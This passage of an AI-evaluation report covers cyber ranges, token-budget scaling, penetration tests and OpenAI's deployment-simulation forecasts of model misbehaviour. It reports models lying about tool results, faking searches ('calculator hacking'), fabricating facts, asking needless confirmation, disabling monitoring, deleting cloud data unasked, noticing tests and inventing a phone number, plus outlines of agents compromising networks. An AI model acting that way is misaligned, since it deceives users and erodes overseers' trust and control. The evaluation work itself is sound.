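A token budget doesn't raise the same worry about realism, because attackers can buy the same tokens as evaluators. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 agent loop turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

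In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. For example, AISI says a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling, so 100 million tokens would give about 35% if the trend held. If the success rate is still rising at the token cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Ordinary criminals could also afford to run a model up to the cap, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

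Low token caps distort results most on long tasks. In a follow-up study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens needed for a task grew with the time it would take a skilled person. The fitted curve implies that a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour range, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, whatever its ability.

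AISI summarises the effect with a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A correction for the cap based on last year's model would therefore have been too small for this year's.

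Extra tokens don't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sensibly recommends reporting a raw score if the curve is flat and accounting for spending if it is still rising.

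Budget experiments are also efficient because one set of runs gives the whole curve. For example, a run of 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 10 million. This method assumes that agents don't pace themselves according to the budget, which evaluators would have to check separately. The large budgets also required a tool that condenses the agent's earlier work to fit its limited memory, and AISI cannot say exactly how much of the gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

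### Changing several features at once

It can be hard to change only one feature. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, first gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work on hacking challenges, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. They then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, with newer models. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This is evidence of what novices can now do, but it doesn't show how much the newer models or the agent contributed, because both changed at once. The environment also changed for one model, which used progress that a different model had left on the target.

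Changing the scaffold can change the safety rules as well as the tools. In *CyberPersistBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 42.4% with a standard scaffold and 44.8% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. The second figure excludes 22 of the 203 tasks because Codex CLI's safety rules blocked all three attempts at them. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the Codex CLI rate to 39.9%, below the standard scaffold's 42.4%.

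Even clean one-feature experiments don't show how features combine. Suppose evaluators have measured three of these four success rates:

| | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 50% | 70% |
| Defender | 20% | ? |

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 50% of runs, a larger token budget alone raises that to 70%, and a defender alone lowers it to 20%. Adding the two effects predicts 40% when both are present. If the defender removes the attacker within minutes, the extra tokens don't help and the rate stays at 20%. If the tokens let the attacker outlast the defender, the rate might be 60%. Statisticians call this departure from addition an interaction, and evaluators can measure it only by testing both changes together. The eight zero scores in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* all come from sessions capped at 60 minutes, and the paper reports no sessions longer than that on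 those networks.

Like the features of real networks, the features of a test environment soon form too many combinations to test them all. Varying several at random is a compromise that needs fewer runs. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* varied the presence of simulated users, the attacker's strategy and which of three machines were missing. This gives up to 32 combinations, and each type of defender was tested in about 30 episodes. That is enough to average over the variations but far too few to estimate how the features interact.

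A feature shared by both sides of a comparison can distort both results unnoticed. The τ-bench studies used the same automatic grader for simulated and human customers, so comparing the two success rates would not have revealed whether customers agreed with the grader. Zhou and colleagues asked the human customers, who judged that 70.6% of the conversations the grader had marked as failures were successes.

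The experiments on defended ranges also kept the planted flaws constant. All ten web servers on the 30-machine network had the same vulnerability, whether or not anyone was defending them. On a network without it, the attacker might have found 2 flags instead of 20, so even a perfect defender could have protected only those 2.

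## Forecasts from simulated deployment checked against production

Experiments that change one feature of a sandbox can't measure the last bracket, ζ − ηₖ, the gap between the most realistic sandbox and reality. For ordinary chatbot behaviour, a developer can measure that gap after releasing a model by counting how often it misbehaves with real users and comparing the count with a forecast made in simulation.

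OpenAI researchers have checked forecasts from simulated deployment against production for several versions of GPT-5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, called deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model.

### How the forecasts are made

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate for release. The team picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, they keep only the prefix, their term for the conversation up to and including that message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

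Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades every new reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a list. An automated audit looks for kinds not yet on the list, and the team adds any that matter. The team then freezes the grading instructions and records the share of replies flagged in each category as the forecast. After release, they apply the same instructions to a sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations.

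Williams and colleagues write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) for the rate when real users talk to GPT-5.4. They use r(5.4 → 5.2) as their forecast of r(5.4).

The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. The prefixes come from real use, so they contain few signs of a test, and a detector labelled simulated and real conversations as tests about equally often. As in the τ-bench studies, the same graders score both the simulated and the real conversations, so a forecast can look perfect even if the graders miss half of all lies.

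### The data and the registered hypotheses

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API traffic, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

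For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI already used, made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

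Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their own method.

### Successes and failures

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000.

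| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its old value, but it tripled, which put it at 21 times the forecast.

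Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others under every model, and any forecast that gets the order roughly right will have one. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

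The registered test gave a similar answer. If graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Three categories largely determine that average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools is roughly cancelled by its loss on fabricated facts, and it also did worse on calculator hacking.

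The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts. It had the lower score in six of the nine categories that both methods cover (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because the last corrections came after they had seen the outcomes. The forecasts filed in March gave p = 0.13.

#### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about whether some misbehaviour will become much more common. The real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

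Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. The models involved gave no unsafe answers to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. These misses are a fair criticism of the test set, but when extremism is excluded, simulated deployment predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 of 10. When smaller changes are also included, the counts are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

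The cutoff of 1.5 also affects the comparison with the old rates. In the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by at least that much, the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8. In the other 9 categories, it came closer in only 3. But by definition, the old rate is off by at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. The simulation seems able to detect large changes, but it also adds errors where little has changed.

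#### New kinds of misbehaviour

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, as the third hypothesis predicted. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for its sensitivity is a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, which showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before release. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was probably the easiest to find.

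### Environment error and prefix shift

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running one more simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from its own real conversations. On a logarithmic scale, the total error then splits exactly:

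log r(5.4) − log r(5.4 → 5.2) = [log r(5.4) − log r(5.4 → 5.4)] + [log r(5.4 → 5.4) − log r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The bracket with r(5.4) is the environment error. Both terms in it use the same model and conversations, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the simulation, such as a search tool that behaves differently than in production. The other bracket is the prefix shift, the effect of using earlier conversations.

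In Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, the prefix corresponds to the conditions x, and the environment error is the discrepancy δ averaged over those conditions. Prefix shift is a separate problem, because even a simulator with no discrepancy gives the wrong average if evaluators run it under the wrong mix of conditions, for example by testing an agent on small networks when the claim is about large ones.

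The two errors can partly cancel, but the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since fixed.

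This is encouraging for chatbots, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The small prefix shift is less reassuring for other uses, because these models replaced one another within months in the same product and the mix of conversations had little time to change.

#### Carrying a correction from one model to the next

When a released model is rerun on prefixes from its own past conversations, each simulated reply can be compared with the reply the model gave in production. These paired trials measure the discrepancy for the released model. Evaluators can apply that measurement to a new model if they assume the discrepancy is the same for both.

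Correcting a forecast for the simulation's error on the previous model improves it for harassment. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation and 56.0 in production, so the simulation was too low by a factor of about 1.5. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same factor gives 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. For sexual content, the correction makes the forecast worse. The simulation had slightly overestimated GPT-5.2's rate, so the correction lowers the GPT-5.4 forecast from 92 to 81, but the actual rate rose to 110. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, the correction reduces the geometric mean error only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39.

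OpenAI now uses a version of this correction. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both cancel, and reports the relative change. When GPT-5.5 replied to its own prefixes, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

According to the same document, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Changing a simulator changes its discrepancy, so the old comparisons no longer measure it. Developers who keep improving their simulators will often face this problem, and could avoid it by keeping the old version running until they have scored its forecasts.

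The errors also show how hard it is to choose a safety margin like the α that Vincent and colleagues add to a sandbox bound. GPT-5.4's real rate was within a factor of four of the forecast for 19 of the 20 behaviours. A developer who chose a margin of four based on those 19 would have been badly wrong about the remaining behaviour.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply often depends only on the conversation, but a coding agent also reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Evaluators usually can't rebuild the whole environment exactly as it was, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm they want to predict.

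Williams and colleagues tested simulated tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, and GPT-5.4 simulated each tool's output.

To measure realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same turn in random order and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator four aids:

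- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the simulated version won 49.5% of the time, and a judge who was guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

That result depends on the judge. In later tests judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated runs won 42% of the time when the tested model was GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% when it was GPT-6 Astra. The tested models had also changed, so a better judge may not fully explain the difference.

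This kind of realism is also weak evidence that a simulator reproduces the frequency of rare events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without asking. If the simulator had doubled or halved that number, the judge's results would hardly have changed.

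Comparing rates directly is a better check. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 redid its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. It then found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use, but published no figures for that comparison.

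The forecast was that Astra would improve on GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 flagged runs in simulation compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect real use, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about use inside the company, where tasks differ from those of public users.

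Williams and colleagues point out that the record of the original task helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one. This would be a serious weakness in a simulated cyberattack. If an agent tries an exploit that no earlier agent has tried, a language model playing the server has to guess whether the exploit works, and the agent's success rate then depends partly on those guesses.

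### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 100,000 of these chats as prefixes, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

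Individual forecasts can be much further off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares WildChat forecasts with real rates for five OpenAI models. They report that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles a long task with tools.

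Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and graders rely on it to detect some kinds of deception. The average error for misaligned behaviours was 2.5 when the grader had the reasoning and 3.1 when it was withheld, a difference that was not statistically significant.

WildChat is therefore good enough for a rough independent check on common chatbot failures. To check agents, outsiders would need a public collection of long sessions with tool use, which Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to help create.

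### Rare events and new abilities

Evaluators need about 3/p simulated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share p of conversations, by the same arithmetic that required 299 real trials for a success rate of 1%. A sample of 100,000 therefore gives at least that chance of seeing a failure that occurs 3 or more times in 100,000 conversations. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

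Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing such a failure. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten daily.

Simulating 30 million conversations would give a 95% chance of producing the failure at least once, but the evaluators would still have to recognise it. If the grader wrongly flags one reply in 100,000, they would have to pick out roughly three real cases from about 300 false alarms.

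Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample more heavily from conversations that look dangerous and then correct for the imbalance, so that evaluators can use fewer runs. If every failure occurs within an identifiable 1% of conversations, 300,000 runs drawn from that 1% are as informative as 30 million drawn at random. But evaluators need to know which conversations are likely to produce failures, and the old conversations must contain whatever triggers the failure.

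The old data may contain nothing that would trigger a new ability. The prefixes record what people asked of an earlier model. If that model couldn't take over a company's network, few users will have given it the tools and access to try, so replaying their conversations with a stronger model won't show that the stronger model can. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities. The sample also probably includes few conversations from serious criminals, who have good reason not to share their data with OpenAI.

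Deployment simulation also measures something different from a dangerous capability evaluation. Finding no attacks in 700,000 ordinary conversations would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 230,000 such conversations lead to one. It would not set an upper limit on how often deliberate attempts at an attack succeed. OpenAI therefore recommends using the method alongside tests that deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

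## Cyber range results and evidence from real networks

OpenAI could score its chatbot forecasts because it can measure how its models behave after release. Nobody has comparable measurements for attacks on company networks, so the best available check on a cyber range is to compare its results with the few cases in which researchers have run agents against real systems or defenders have caught criminals using agents.

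### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, contains a vulnerable route that its designers left for the attacker to find. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and neither range has defenders.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one is better at this range. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time.

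The Cooling Tower results are clearer evidence of a change. The earlier checkpoint never completed the range, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first result was therefore not an upper limit for Mythos Preview, which surpassed it before Anthropic released another model.

As in its earlier report on Mythos Preview, AISI limits its claim to small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered.

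### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the range's protections, including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to do it.

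| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
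| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The much-quoted time of five hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't set an upper bound on its capabilities.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) claims that the models compromised a more secure network without human help, using routes nobody had intentionally placed there. AISI also saw new behavior from both models, which formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

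#### What AISI left out

The range had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run network. The missing updates matter less for claims about ordinary companies, because many are even further behind on updates.

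Other differences could raise or lower the success rate. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

The most important flaw was an accidentally misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The 12 successes are therefore evidence about what happens after a break-in and can't be used to estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get in from outside.

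A single accidental router misconfiguration doesn't show how common such flaws are in real networks, and a success rate for real networks depends on that. The flaw does have some realism, since real companies misconfigure routers too and this mistake survived expert review. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two starting points, outside the network and with a foothold, separately.

#### Is Zero Energy a hardened target?

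A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, particularly on the second criterion.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two organisations are probably using "hardened" differently. Experts designed Zero Energy to be secure, but it ran with some protections turned off, without recent updates and with nobody monitoring it. It is more secure than The Last Ones but less secure than a bank with security staff on duty overnight.

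Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular ran it in cooperation with OpenAI.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, with success rates of 100% versus 0% on Zero Energy and 38% versus 15% on FrontierCyber. A range with one network and one objective can easily produce a gap as large as Zero Energy's, because a small improvement may be enough to get past the step where the weaker model always fails. Across FrontierCyber's 226 targets, the same improvement shows up as a gradual rise.

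The difficulty labels are another reason to be wary of extrapolation. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Experts who can't rank real targets by difficulty within one test set will struggle to say how much harder a real company is than Zero Energy. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

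### Ten professionals and a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran agents against the live computer science network of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Every participant received an ordinary student account.

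The team paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. They also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the team scored the first ten.

Each valid weakness earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. A participant who confirmed a weakness but didn't exploit it lost a few points instead of earning the exploitation score. The better version of ARTEMIS reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real, and came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4.

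The team devised its own scoring formula, but the result doesn't depend much on it. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. Lin and colleagues also compare the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants", $18 an hour, with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, behind five of the ten people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

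#### A benchmark that missed the difference

Lin and colleagues also ran the cheaper version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of sandboxed hacking challenges where other agents already had scores. Three agents therefore have results both in a sandbox and on a real network.

| Agent | Cybench success rate | Points on the university network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
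| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With the same model, the two scaffolds did about equally well in the Cybench sandbox, but ARTEMIS earned nearly three times as many points as the other on the real network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation rather than security knowledge, and that these help across thousands of machines but hardly matter on one. An evaluator who had only the Cybench scores would have concluded that ARTEMIS offered no advantage.

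The two CyAgent rows even change places, though this may be chance because each agent attacked the university only once. The gap between the scaffolds is harder to dismiss as chance, because CyAgent stopped after less than two hours and reported mostly the kind of weakness an automatic scanner finds.

#### A real network without real defence

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions that their systems flagged and that they would normally have blocked. For the attackers, the real network therefore behaved much like an undefended range. If the staff had blocked those actions for half of the participants, the study would have measured the effect of this defence.

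The target also wasn't especially hard, since all ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system. Together they found 49 different weaknesses, but no individual found more than 13, and many of the 49 appeared in only one or two people's reports. A clean result from any one tester, human or AI, would therefore have been poor evidence that the network was safe.

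ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses that people found. When the team later gave it hints about four of these, it found each at least once. It mainly had trouble noticing what was worth pursuing, and a criminal with some experience could help with that. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, as many agents did in 2025.

### AISI's search of its own platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers also spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for faults in the cloud platform that AISI's researchers work on. The engineers used a staging copy, which is a full duplicate for trying out changes, with no real data or users. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to read other people's data.

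The engineers tried three methods:

- a coding agent read the platform's source code and listed possible faults
- an autonomous agent probed the staging copy by itself
- a security researcher directed a model step by step, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious faults and the most false alarms. It was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time overall, because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered.

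Both other methods found a serious, previously unknown misconfiguration. Exploiting it took five steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' work. One model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the fault, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study carried out with AISI.

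This is the closest match between the ranges and a real system. Zero Energy was meant to test for this sort of five-step chain, which nobody planted, in a platform that security specialists built and use. However, this is only one platform, and the organisation that owns it knows better than most how to get good work out of these models.

The exercise also gives some information about defence, because the copy had the same monitoring as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain access rights. But nobody was trying to stop the agent, so AISI can't say whether those alerts would have come in time.

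### The case for open-world evaluations

ARTEMIS and the cloud search resemble the "open-world evaluations" that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In these evaluations, an agent gets one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and experts read the logs instead of relying on an automatic score.

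One argument for them is that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to train on, which inflates scores. An agent may also fail a task because of a usage limit or a web form unrelated to the skill being tested. Kapoor and colleagues add that evaluators need a large sample only to estimate average performance. To learn whether something is possible at all, they can spend the whole budget on one good attempt.

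In their own first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after forgetting where some login details were. According to the logs, it also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on development, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

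Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other groups can't repeat the trials exactly, and that differences between runs may be larger than differences between agents. One success in one attempt, with no help, supports a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the success rate. If a person stepped in, that bound applies to the agent and its helper together. One way around this last problem is to also run an agent without help, as in AISI's cloud search, where the autonomous agent found the same fault as the model that a researcher was directing.

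They describe these evaluations as a way to find the upper bound of what agents can do, but in Barnett and Thiergart's terms, a success establishes only a lower bound.

Repeating such trials often enough to measure a success rate would be expensive, but supervising them and finding willing organisations would be harder. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $944 for 16 hours, so the 299 trials needed to show a success rate below 1% would cost about $280,000. A team member also watched every session, ready to stop it, and doing this for 299 trials would take nearly 4,800 hours. The evaluators would also need 299 organisations to agree to take part.

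### Attacks that defenders have noticed

Criminals attack without permission, so their attacks might offer a less selective sample. The British evidence changed quickly in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same position on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Victims often discover and report attacks late, which may explain why the rise became visible only two months after it began.

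The NCSC describes attackers using automated frameworks that security testers had built for legitimate work, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks are fast, exhaustive and cheap to run. But the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Similarly, the AI models that reached outside systems during tests in the summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

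A week after that account, NCSC responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because AISI tested some of the strongest models with their safeguards off, while the criminals used whatever cheap models would comply with their requests. The criminals also had little reason to attempt anything like Zero Energy while easier targets were available.

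A rise in attacks doesn't show how often they succeed, which is what a range is meant to predict. If criminals succeed in 2% of 1,000 attempts one month and 1% of 10,000 attempts the next, the number of break-ins rises from 20 to 100 while the success rate halves. The NCSC's account gives neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes, so it can't be compared with a range score.

### Whether the ranges and the field agree

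Cyber range results and evidence from real networks agree fairly well on what agents can broadly do. The Last Ones and Zero Energy suggest that an agent with a foothold can link many small steps into a serious compromise, and an agent did so on AISI's own platform. ARTEMIS found and exploited weaknesses on a live network about as well as good professionals.

The range results and the evidence from real networks can't yet be compared numerically, because nobody has run the same agent with the same goal on a range and on its real counterpart. So none of this evidence gives a value for ζ − ηₖ, the gap between the most realistic range and reality. The models also differ: ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and the criminals mostly used weaker models than the ones AISI tested. The evidence above is consistent with a real success rate of either 15% or 80% for GPT-6.2 Astra against small companies.

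Only the Cybench comparison has both sandbox and real scores for the same agents, and the sandbox scores did not predict a large difference in the real ones. The sample is small, and Cybench is an older, easier kind of test than a range. Still, the result should make evaluators less confident that two agents with equal range scores are equally dangerous.

#### How the field cases came to be known

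More field reports would help less than their number suggests, because each kind reaches the public through a filter.

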